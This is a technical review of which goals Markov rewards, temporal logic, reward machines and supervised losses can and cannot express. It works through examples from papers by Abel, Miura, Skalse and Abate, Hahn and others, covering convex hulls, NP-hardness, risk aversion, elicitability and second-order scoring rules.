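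The appendix proof by Abel and colleagues contains a small error. It bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which would give 3 for a single acceptable policy, when the correct figure is 8. The bound should also include the number of states. The corrected bound is still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

A policy ordering doesn't need a fringe, because the designer's comparisons supply the constraints. A complete ranking of 81 policies takes 80 constraints, one for each neighbouring pair. For a trajectory ordering, the program replaces visitation vectors with discounted state-action counts taken directly from each trajectory.

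### A geometric version

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats each visitation vector as a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

A reward with a threshold accepts every policy whose value reaches the threshold, so it divides the space in two along a flat boundary. One reward and one threshold can therefore separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets don't meet. This corresponds to the looser reading of acceptability.

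In the two-state task, 1-2 is the point (5.26, 0, 0, 4.74) and 2-1 is (0, 5.26, 4.74, 0). The point halfway between them is (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), which is also halfway between 1-1 and 2-2. The hulls meet there, so one reward isn't enough. A meeting point like this is a proof of failure that the designer can check by hand. An even mixture of the good policies has the same visitation vector as an even mixture of the bad ones, so the two mixtures have equal value under every reward.

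Several rewards together can express tasks that a single reward cannot, if each has its own threshold and a policy must reach all of them. Miura shows that a suitable set of rewards exists exactly when no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones, and that the designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. The two-state task needs two rewards. The first is 1 whenever the agent takes action 2, and its threshold is 2. The second is −1 for the same action, and its threshold is −8.

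| Policy | First value (at least 2) | Second value (at least −8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 0 | 0 | Fails the first |
| 1-2 | 4.74 | −4.74 | Passes |
| 2-1 | 5.26 | −5.26 | Passes |
| 2-2 | 10 | −10 | Fails the second |

Together, the thresholds require the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8.

Miura also proves that any set of acceptable deterministic policies can be expressed by some collection of rewards and thresholds, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visitation vector as an unacceptable one. This is because a deterministic policy's visitation vector is a corner of the space of possible vectors, and a corner is never an average of other points. If a designer is willing to use any number of rewards, the check therefore almost always passes, and she learns little from it.

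The check can also pass when the agent can do something the designer never considered. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in each state. This policy's visitation vector is (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37) and its two values are 5 and −5, so it passes both thresholds, although half the time it takes the same action twice in a row. If the designer adds this policy to her unacceptable list, no number of rewards is enough, because the policy lies exactly halfway between the two acceptable ones. Many training methods produce policies that choose actions at random, so a check that covers only deterministic policies can be misleading.

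Miura left an algorithm for future work. Linear programming can test either condition, however, since each asks only whether certain weighted averages exist.

### Experiments on random tasks

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on small random environments to see how often tasks cannot be expressed. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each set under both readings. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. To control how much the policies differed, they started with a random policy and generated each additional one by tossing a weighted coin in every state to decide whether to change the action.

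In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. More were expressible under the looser reading than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and fell clearly as those policies became more dissimilar. The one-action-at-a-time test helps explain the effect of dissimilarity, since policies that differ in many states are unlikely to be connected through other acceptable policies. In the standard environment, only 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs of policies differ in a single state. A task with two acceptable policies chosen at random therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of being expressible.

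These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. But the results are a poor guide to how often real tasks are inexpressible, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random. A designer who accepts one route to a goal will often accept another that differs by one harmless step. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they sampled.

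In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm produces. They used the textbook grid with the goal and the fire, and made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, which were extremely cautious, an agent next to the fire chose an action that couldn't lead into it and relied on a slip to move forward. The researchers then trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times.

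With the computed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, they did not quite match one, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. The comparison gives the computed reward an advantage, since the designer had already worked out what the agent should do in every square. It shows that the algorithm's output can be used for training, but not that running the check saves the designer work.

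### The cost of listing policies

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the designer's list, but that list can be very long. In the textbook grid, the agent chooses among four directions in each of nine squares, so there are 262,144 deterministic policies. Checking two acceptable policies is easy because they have at most 54 fringe policies between them. But a designer may want to rank all 262,144. Abel and colleagues estimate that the work of solving the linear program grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so this ranking would take about 10¹⁶ steps.

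A complete list is impossible for larger systems, such as language models. A designer can reduce the number of unknowns by making the reward a weighted sum of a few chosen features, but she still needs a way to specify which behaviour is acceptable. Miura's formulation helps a little because it lets her leave policies unclassified, but a pass then covers only the policies she has listed.

### Rewards with only a few possible values

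The algorithm may also return any real number as a reward, but designers often want simpler rewards, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success. Abel and colleagues prove that restricting rewards in this way makes the check *NP-hard*, which means a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x or y or z". In the reward-design problem, the agent makes one choice and then lands in a final state worth 0 or 1. Each variable x has two final states, "x" and "not x", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer requires that action's value to be strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two states must be worth 1, and the rewards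 amount to an assignment of true and false. For the clause "x or y or z", another action leads to "x", "y" or "z" with equal probability and must be worth more than 0, so at least one of the three must be true. A fast way to decide whether suitable rewards exist would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

With unrestricted rewards, the difficulty disappears because linear programming can give both "x" and "not x" a reward of 0.5, which makes the variable half true and satisfies the requirements without solving the puzzle. A designer can therefore run the check with unrestricted rewards first. If it fails, no two-valued reward can work either, but if it passes, finding a two-valued reward that works may still be hard.

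Exact checks also become harder when the designer wants to minimize the cost of changing a reward. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) considers a designer who modifies an existing reward at the lowest possible cost so that the agent adopts some policy from an admissible set. Even approximating that cost is NP-hard. In one version of the problem, it is NP-hard to approximate the cost to within a factor close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 pairs, that factor is nearly 100.

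### When the environment is uncertain

A designer who doesn't know which of several environments the agent will face can combine their constraints into one linear program. Abel and colleagues show that solving this program finds a reward that expresses the task in every environment, whenever one exists. They also show that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward works for all of them.

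Their example has two environments with the same three states. The agent starts in one state and moves at random to "left" or "right". It must take action 1 in "left" and action 2 in "right". In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other side, so the required behaviour takes it to "left" and keeps it there. In the second environment the actions have the opposite effects, so the same behaviour takes the agent to "right" and keeps it there. A reward that depends only on the state must favour "left" in the first environment and "right" in the second.

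Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will be in. Their example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it depends on a reward that ignores the agent's actions. The earlier recipe, a reward of 1 for the correct action in each state, works in both environments. If the designer can write the task as a list of allowed actions for each state, a penalty for any other action makes every acceptable policy optimal however the environment behaves. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are also counterexamples for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't give one. The environment does matter for policy orderings, as the two-state rankings showed.

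The margin ε gives the designer some protection against errors in the model. If every reward is between −1 and 1, an error in a policy's visitation vector can't change its value by more than the sum of the absolute errors in the vector's entries. If that sum is below ε/2 for every acceptable and fringe policy, the acceptable policies still have higher values than the fringe ones. In the example with 1-1 as the only acceptable policy, the margin of 9.5 allows an error of about 4.7 in each vector, which is large because each vector's entries add up to only 10. If the margin were 0.01, a small error could change the ranking, so the designer would have reason to distrust a pass.

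Another response is to use rewards that don't depend on the environment. *Tiered Reward* (2022) sorts states into tiers from bad to good and sets the reward for each tier by a general rule. The resulting behaviour is provably Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better at reaching good states and avoiding bad ones without doing worse in some other respect. The designer doesn't need a model of the environment, but she can't choose which trade-off the agent makes.

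### Attempts to scale the check

Research since 2023 has mostly worked around the exact check instead of extending it to large environments. A result from inverse reinforcement learning helps explain why. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) study an algorithm that uses samples of an expert's choices to try to compute every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. They prove that the algorithm may need at least as many samples as there are states, even when a few known features determine the rewards and transitions.

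The proof uses an environment where the agent chooses one of two actions and then stops. Every reward in the class gives the same amount θ for action 1 in all states and 0 for action 2. If the expert always takes action 1, any θ ≥ 0 makes its policy optimal. If it takes action 2 in a single state and action 1 in the rest, only θ = 0 does. An algorithm without data on the expert's choice in every state can't distinguish the two cases.

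In this example, a positive θ makes "always take action 1" the best policy, so the signal class can express it. The class can't express a policy that takes action 1 in every state but one, because that policy is optimal only when θ = 0, which makes all policies equally good. In an environment with a million states, an exact check that skipped one state could therefore give the wrong answer.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. For a candidate reward, they measure how much more the best policy would earn than the expert does. Suppose the expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is nearly compatible with that choice, because the expert earns only 0.01 less than the best policy. If the muffin is worth 0 instead, the difference is 1. An exact test would reject both rewards. In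 environments with the feature structure described above, the number of samples needed to learn the transitions for this score depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

This makes the method usable in much larger environments, but it only tests a reward the designer supplies. A poor score for one candidate doesn't show that every other reward would fail. A good score can also be uninformative, because a reward of zero everywhere scores perfectly unless the designer adds a condition like the algorithm's margin.

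Other work combines information from several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not determine a reward well enough for use in another, and confirms across 200 random layouts that the layout affects how much ambiguity remains. It proposes choosing environments whose constraints complement one another. This helps a designer identify the right reward if the class she is considering contains it, but doesn't tell her whether it does.

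Researchers have also developed larger signal classes, which a designer can use when the check fails. A *reward machine*, like the reward bundle, tracks the past with a finite-state machine, so it can't count without limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward machines to a strictly larger set of tasks, including those that require matching nested steps, such as closing doors in the reverse of the order the agent opened them. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting and conditions that depend on earlier observations.

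Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of writing goals and list eight of them, including constrained, risk-sensitive and temporal-logic goals, as more expressive than Markov reward. This comparison helps a designer choose a more expressive class of goals, but it doesn't show whether that class can express her task. Abel and Ho also note that preference-based accounts of goals have so far paid little attention to computational complexity.

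## Kinds of goal that scalar reward cannot express

An exact check needs a model of the environment and a list of policies. A designer can often do without both, because the wording of some goals shows that scalar reward cannot express them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove this for goals that combine several objectives, goals that take risk into account, and goals about what an agent could do. Limits on expected cost and goals in temporal logic cause similar problems.

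Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce a complete ranking of policies, including policies that choose actions at random. If the designer only needs one deterministic policy to be optimal, a suitable reward always exists. How serious these failures are therefore depends on how much of the ranking the designer needs.

### Several objectives at once

Suppose a designer scores every policy for an autonomous taxi on speed and on safety. Each score is the expected discounted sum of its own Markov reward, and she has some rule for turning the two scores into a ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that if any scalar Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of her original rewards does too:

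R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

The same holds for any number of objectives. If fixed weights can't reproduce her rule, no scalar reward can.

The visitation vector helps explain why. A policy's value under any reward is a weighted sum of the entries in that vector, and so is each of its scores. If the rule depends only on the scores, two policies with equal scores must have equal values. Since the value is a weighted sum that can change only when the scores do, it must be a linear combination of the scores, plus a constant.

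Scalar reward cannot express the goal of maximising the worse of two expected scores. Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which scores (1, 0), and action B, which scores (0, 1). If it tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5). The worse score is then 0.5, compared with 0 for either action alone, so the coin toss is the best choice under this goal. But under any scalar reward, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for A and B, so it can't be higher than both.

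To check for a goal that scalar reward cannot express, the designer can take two policies and imagine tossing a coin to decide which one the agent follows. If she likes the coin toss more than both policies, or less than both, no scalar reward ranks policies as she does.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and covers every possible gamble over them. The reinforcement learning version allows infinitely many trajectories and covers only the gambles that some policy can produce.

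They apply the theorem to four common rules, and each fails except in cases where it has become trivial:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward still works |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first score, with later scores only breaking ties | No two of the rewards produce different rankings, apart from exact reversals and rewards that rank all policies equally |
| Worst score | By the lowest score | The same reward gives the lowest score for every policy |
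| Thresholds met | By how many scores reach their thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Constraint | By the second score, among policies whose first score reaches a threshold | Every policy reaches the threshold, none does, or both rewards rank policies identically |

The lexicographic result is consistent with the earlier point that, in a known environment, a large enough penalty ranks deterministic policies correctly, because Skalse and Abate also include random policies. A random policy can take a dangerous action with any probability, however small, so there is no smallest difference in risk, and any finite penalty will rank some of these policies wrongly.

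### Limits on expected cost

Designers often want an agent to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected cost below some limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can break the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. In their example, an agent chooses left or right twice. Suppose each left earns 1 and costs 1, each right earns and costs nothing, and the expected cost may not exceed 1.

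| Prospect | Expected earnings | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of right-left and right-right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Left-left | 2 | 2 | No |
| The right-left/right-right mixture, mixed evenly with right-right | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Left-left, mixed evenly with right-right | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The designer prefers the prospect in the first row to left-left because left-left exceeds the limit. When she mixes each of them evenly with right-right, both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing left-left earns more reward, so her preference reverses. The limit applies to an average, so a run that adds nothing to the total can offset one that exceeds the limit.

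One possible repair is to subtract a penalty λ from the earnings for each unit of cost. A policy's value is then (1 − λ) times its expected number of lefts. The agent always goes left when λ is below 1 and always goes right when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every policy has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to stay within the limit.

If the designer wants to limit the cost of each run to 1, rather than limit the average cost, then left-left is unacceptable whatever she mixes it with. A penalty for going left twice expresses this goal, provided that the reward can depend on the first choice and that she would accept a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.

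### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Many people would choose the sure 5, but an agent that maximizes expected return takes the gamble, which averages 5.5.

Economists usually represent this kind of caution with a *concave* utility function, which gives less weight to each additional unit of payoff. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the sure payoff is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. A designer might therefore look for a second Markov reward whose return is always the square root of the original return.

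Skalse and Abate prove that she won't find one if γ is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every conceivable trajectory. Under those conditions, any two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns related by

G₁ = bG₂ + a

where b is positive. A change of this kind, called *affine*, rescales every expected return in the same way, so the agent is exactly as willing to gamble as before. This rules out the usual exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utility functions. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on γ is necessary, but designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more anyway.

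Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can earn 1 at each of two steps. The square roots of the possible totals, 0, 1 and 2, are 0, 1 and about 1.41. Earning 1 at the second step should therefore add 1 if the agent earned nothing at the first, and about 0.41 if it earned 1, but a Markov reward has to give the same amount in both cases.

The theorem doesn't apply when only some trajectories are possible. If the agent chooses once between the sure 5 and the gamble and then stops, the designer can set the reward to the square root of the final amount. Any transformation works in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way and so reveals the whole history. This is also why the top return in the earlier example with three trajectories could be raised from 3 to 10 without changing their order. Skalse and Abate give such cases little weight because the designer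 would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Reward can express a concave utility if the state includes the running total, because the reward at each step can then equal the increase in utility. Penalties on variance are harder to express. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy's score is its mean total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, but the agent has to remember the first number.

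Bowling and colleagues say that adding this information to the state overcomes the problem. This does allow a reward to make the right policy optimal, but the reward still can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. Under the same rule, a sure total of 0 and a two-in-three chance of 1 both score 0. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a one-in-three chance of 1, which scores −1/3. The ranking therefore fails the coin-toss test however much the agent remembers.

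### Goals about what remains possible

"You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep the ability to return, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what could or must be the case. They represent these goals with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. For example, an agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start.

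In a known environment, an ordinary reward can have the same effect if the designer finds every state from which return is impossible and attaches the penalty to those states. But no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on the transition function. Suppose an agent can enter a storeroom in either of two buildings, and the door locks behind it in only one of them. Entering should be penalised in the building where the door locks and permitted in the other, even if the rooms look identical.

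Skalse and Abate give two answers to the objection that a designer only needs a reward for the environment she has. First, she would have to list the dangerous states by hand, when much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that an agent can learn in an environment nobody has mapped. Second, if a simulation underestimates how easily the agent could slip into an unsafe state, a rule against going near such states protects better than a rule against entering them.

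One possible repair for this failure is to include in the agent's observations a reliable estimate of whether it can still return, so that an ordinary reward can depend on that estimate. The difficulty is then obtaining the estimate, which the agent may have to learn from experience.

### Goals written in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a language for describing how events unfold, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A typical formula requires an agent to end up in a goal area and stay there forever, without ever touching a trap. LTL describes only what happens along a run, so it can't express modal goals. A policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

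Researchers usually translate a formula into an *automaton*, a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them. For goals without an end point, whether a run succeeds depends on which transitions happen infinitely often. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain why rewarding accepting transitions can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the goal. Suppose one policy always makes an accepting transition every ten steps, so it is certain to satisfy the goal. Another has a 50% chance of making one at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, the reliable policy averages 0.1 per step and the unreliable one averages 0.5.

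An early translation by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a related problem. It used a Rabin automaton, which lists pairs of good and bad transitions. A run satisfies the goal if, for at least one pair, good transitions keep happening and bad ones eventually stop. The method used one pair chosen in advance, rewarding its good transitions and penalising its bad ones.

Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of four cells. The agent must settle in either of two cells and never enter a forbidden one. It can stay where it is or move. A move takes it to the neighbour in its row with probability p and to the neighbour in its column otherwise. Both neighbours of the starting cell are acceptable, so a policy that moves once and then stays always succeeds. But each of the two rewards is earned by settling in only one of those cells. If an agent maximising that reward lands in the other cell,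 it keeps moving and may enter the forbidden one. The chance of settling in the rewarded cell is 1/(2 − p) for one reward and 1/(1 + p) for the other. At p = 0.5, both are two in three, so an agent that maximises either reward violates the formula a third of the time.

Their solution uses a different automaton, which marks some transitions as accepting and none as bad. They also add a final state to the environment, and only this state gives a reward. Each accepting transition sends the agent there with a small probability, 1 − ζ. An agent that keeps making accepting transitions forever will eventually reach the final state, however rarely it makes them, but an agent that stops making them may never reach it.

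Hahn and colleagues prove that when ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Their proof shows that it is enough to have

(1 − ζ) × f < δ

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before it settles into permanent behaviour, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 10 and δ is 0.01, then 1 − ζ must be below 0.001. A designer who doesn't know the environment won't know f or δ. However, any ζ works if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty.

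The researchers tested the method on 21 small problems, the largest with 122 environment states, and a model checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the agent learned. One problem exposed a practical weakness. It had one route that passed through many accepting transitions but led to a dead end, and another that had none along the way but led to success. At low values of ζ, the learning algorithm rated the two routes equally, so the policy succeeded only half the time. The policy switched to the right route only when ζ was close to 1, although in theory any value should have worked.

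### What an agent can learn about "forever"

Some goals are hard to learn even when they are correctly translated into a reward. Suppose the goal is "always stay safe", and one action is perfectly safe while another causes an accident once in a billion steps on average. Repeating the first action forever satisfies the goal with probability 1, while repeating the second satisfies it with probability 0. An agent could not tell the two actions apart in any practical number of trials.

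Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that some kinds of translation from linear temporal logic (LTL) to reward don't exist. They also proved that, for safety goals, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance. That year, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that such a guarantee is possible only for LTL formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps.

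Later methods give a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) converts these goals into long-run average rewards while preserving optimal policies. Designers can then use standard algorithms for average reward, and the agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit, but the guarantee doesn't bound how long it takes to learn a good one. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work and also covers mean payoff, the long-run average of an ordinary reward.

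Many practical tasks end, which removes most of the difficulty. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs. One example is a game in which the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door, avoiding lava throughout. Any such formula has an equivalent automaton that accepts or rejects the finished run. In the worst case the automaton's size is double-exponential in the length of the formula, but it is often small in practice.

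### Reward machines

A reward machine attaches rewards to the transitions of an automaton like this one. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes an office robot that must visit one room, then another, and then return to its starting point. The robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. The machine records which stage the robot has reached, and the designer adds the stage to the state, like the extra bit in the two-state task, so that standard learning algorithms work.

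The machine must detect events such as "the robot is in the left office", and the designer usually writes a separate *labelling function* to do this in each environment. Krug and Neider remove this step by putting conditions on the raw state, such as a range of coordinates, directly into the machine. They prove that learning with a given machine converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, and they report the same results as existing reward-machine methods. Their second algorithm learns the machine itself, starting with a single state and revising the machine whenever the reward it predicts differs from the one the environment gives. This reveals the structure of a reward that already exists, so it can't help a designer who has yet to find a reward for her goal.

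*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task description in ordinary language. A language model uses it to write a reward machine, and a vision-language model identifies the relevant events in images. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the system tracks how likely the task is to be at each stage instead of committing to one. It succeeded more often than existing methods based on vision-language models in all three test domains, which included robotic manipulation and collecting objects in 3D. This saves the designer much manual work, but a valid reward machine can still encode a misunderstanding of her description.

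Reward machines with discounting also can't fully express the goal of keeping something true forever. Subramani and colleagues point out that the value a reward machine assigns to a policy changes continuously as the policy changes. Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action with probability q at every step. The objective "always stay safe" gives a value of 1 when q is 0 and a value of 0 for every larger q. To match this ranking, a reward machine would have to give all policies with q above 0 the same value, but by continuity the policy with q = 0 would then get that value too.

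A designer probably does not want this ranking, because it treats a policy that has an accident once in a million years as no better than one that has an accident every day. An ordinary penalty for accidents ranks these policies more sensibly and still puts the perfectly safe policy first.

### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Temporal logic, reward machines and multiple objectives all extend what a designer can express, which raises the question of whether one of them could replace the others. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of stating objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether, in every finite environment, the first formalism can express every policy ranking that the second can.

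Several popular formalisms can express objectives that the others can't. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can require something to hold forever, but every run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. In an environment without randomness, each deterministic policy therefore has a value of 0 or 1, so no formula can strictly rank three of them. Long-run average reward can rank all three but ignores differences that occur only early in a run. Applying a function to the expected return can express "succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better", which no reward for individual trajectories can express. Reward machines, and rewards with a bonus or penalty for randomness, can also express rankings that the other formalisms here can't.

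The most expressive formalisms are hard to use. One allows any function of several expected returns, but it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full power. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000 rewards. Another result depends on encoding an infinite trajectory in a single real number, which a computer with finite precision can't do. Arbitrary policy orderings express everything by definition, because the designer has to supply the ranking herself.

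Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the expressive limits, but their judgment about optimisation is less secure because they didn't study it systematically and only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. Their comparison also covers only policies that ignore history. If policies can remember the past, reward machines can express some rankings that formalisms near the top of the expressiveness ordering can't.

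### How much the failures matter

A designer whose goal fails these tests doesn't have to abandon it, because she may be able to train for it with a different algorithm. Skalse and Abate cite existing methods for lexicographic goals, constraints, risk and some modal goals. They also sketch a general method for several objectives. If a smooth function U combines the scores J₁ to Jₖ, the agent can improve U by following

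∇U = (∂U/∂J₁)∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₖ)∇Jₖ

Each update uses a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change as the scores do. For example, if the goal is a smoothed version of "maximise the worse score" and an agent scores (0.8, 0.2), most of the weight goes to the second objective until its score catches up. Reinforcement learning can therefore be suitable for such goals. The expressibility result still holds, because a designer who uses a standard algorithm with a single fixed reward can't train for them.

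Another reply is that a reward shouldn't have to rank every policy correctly, because a designer usually wants one good policy and has no opinion about most of the others. Skalse and Abate give the usual answer that training often stops short of the best policy. This is a good reason to care about the ranking, but not about every part of it. Training is unlikely to depend on whether a reward correctly orders two policies whose risks differ by one in a trillion.

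Some failures disappear when only the best policy matters. In a known environment, a finite penalty can make the best lexicographic policy optimal, and the method of Hahn and colleagues does the same for temporal logic. Other failures remain even then. The best policy under "maximise the worse score" may have to choose at random, and no Markov reward makes such a policy better than every deterministic one. A variance penalty may require memory that the state doesn't contain, and a modal goal may require a different reward in every environment. A designer can look for these problems by asking whether her ideal policy would ever need randomness, memory or information about which environment it is in.

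How much she loses by using a scalar reward anyway is mostly an open question, and Skalse and Abate suggest bounding the worst case as future work. In the example with actions A and B, the loss can be total. Unequal weights lead the agent to choose the same action every time, so its worse score is 0 when it could have been 0.5. If the weights are equal, all policies tie, so the reward does nothing to prevent the same result.

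## Goals that a loss function or preference model cannot express

*Supervised learning* trains a model without a reward, by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes and adjusting it to reduce a loss. The designer usually wants the model to report some quantity, such as a day's average rainfall or the chance that a borrower will default. A loss expresses this objective only if reporting the true quantity gives a lower expected loss than reporting anything else. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some loss does this for every probability distribution the designer needs to consider.

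The mean and the median are both elicitable. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability two-thirds and 9 with probability one-third. If the loss is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, the best report is 3, which is the mean. If the loss is the absolute difference, the best report is 0, which is the median. A designer who wants the mean but uses the absolute difference will get an accurate report of the median instead.

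### The level set test

Some quantities are not elicitable, meaning that they have no suitable loss. Many of them can be identified by checking whether their level sets are convex, a test that Frongillo and Kash (2015) credit to Osband in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. A *level set* contains all the distributions that share one value of the quantity, such as all those with a mean of 3. If the quantity is elicitable, every level set is convex, so mixing two distributions from the set always gives another distribution in it. This holds because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so a report that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture.

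The variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does an outcome certain to be 1, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1/4. So no loss can elicit the variance. The coin-toss test for rewards relies on the same averaging.

The mode, or most likely value, passes the test because its level sets are convex, but no loss elicits it. Whether a loss exists can also depend on which distributions the designer includes. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that no loss elicits the variance if those distributions include two with equal variances but different means, along with some mixture of the two. If the designer knows that every distribution has a mean of 0, the variance is the average squared outcome, which squared loss can elicit.

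A designer who doesn't know the mean can ask the model to report it as well. The model gives two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and for an outcome y its loss is

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)²

The best reports are the mean of y for r₁ and the mean of y² for r₂, and the designer can then calculate the variance as r₂ − r₁². When 0 and 1 are equally likely, both reports are 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term *elicitation complexity* for the number of values a model must report for the designer to calculate the quantity she wants. Frongillo and Kash prove that the variance needs two values. They have to exclude some artificial quantities, since a single real number could otherwise encode a whole distribution.

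Another repair is to compute the loss from more than one outcome per prediction. According to *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017), the variance becomes elicitable when the loss uses two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average, so the model can learn to predict that. But it is difficult to get two outcomes for the same input. Each loan, for example, has only one outcome, because the borrower either defaults or doesn't.

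### Asking a model how unsure it is of its probabilities

A weather model may give a 50% chance of rain because good evidence shows that the conditions are evenly balanced, or because it has no evidence about them. To separate the two cases, some researchers train models to report a probability distribution over probabilities. The spread of this *second-order* prediction should show how uncertain the forecast probability is.

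Suitable losses for ordinary probabilities have existed for decades. One is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper*, meaning a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting the probability they believe. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described proper scores as encouraging forecasters to be honest. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss does the same for second-order predictions and concluded that none seems to.

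Suppose, for example, that one model is certain a coin is fair, while another thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both assign probability 0.5 to heads on the next toss. If the loss depends only on the report and that toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both models. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, so no such loss can make honesty the only best policy for both.

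Bengs and colleagues go further and state conditions under which a loss can't even be *proper*, meaning that honesty is at least tied for best. For classification, they give two:

- The loss is nearly continuous, and one report has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives the actual outcome a higher average probability.
- The loss sometimes favours a report that gives the actual outcome a lower average probability, as it may when the designer penalises confident reports. A further condition limits how the losses for the other outcomes compare.

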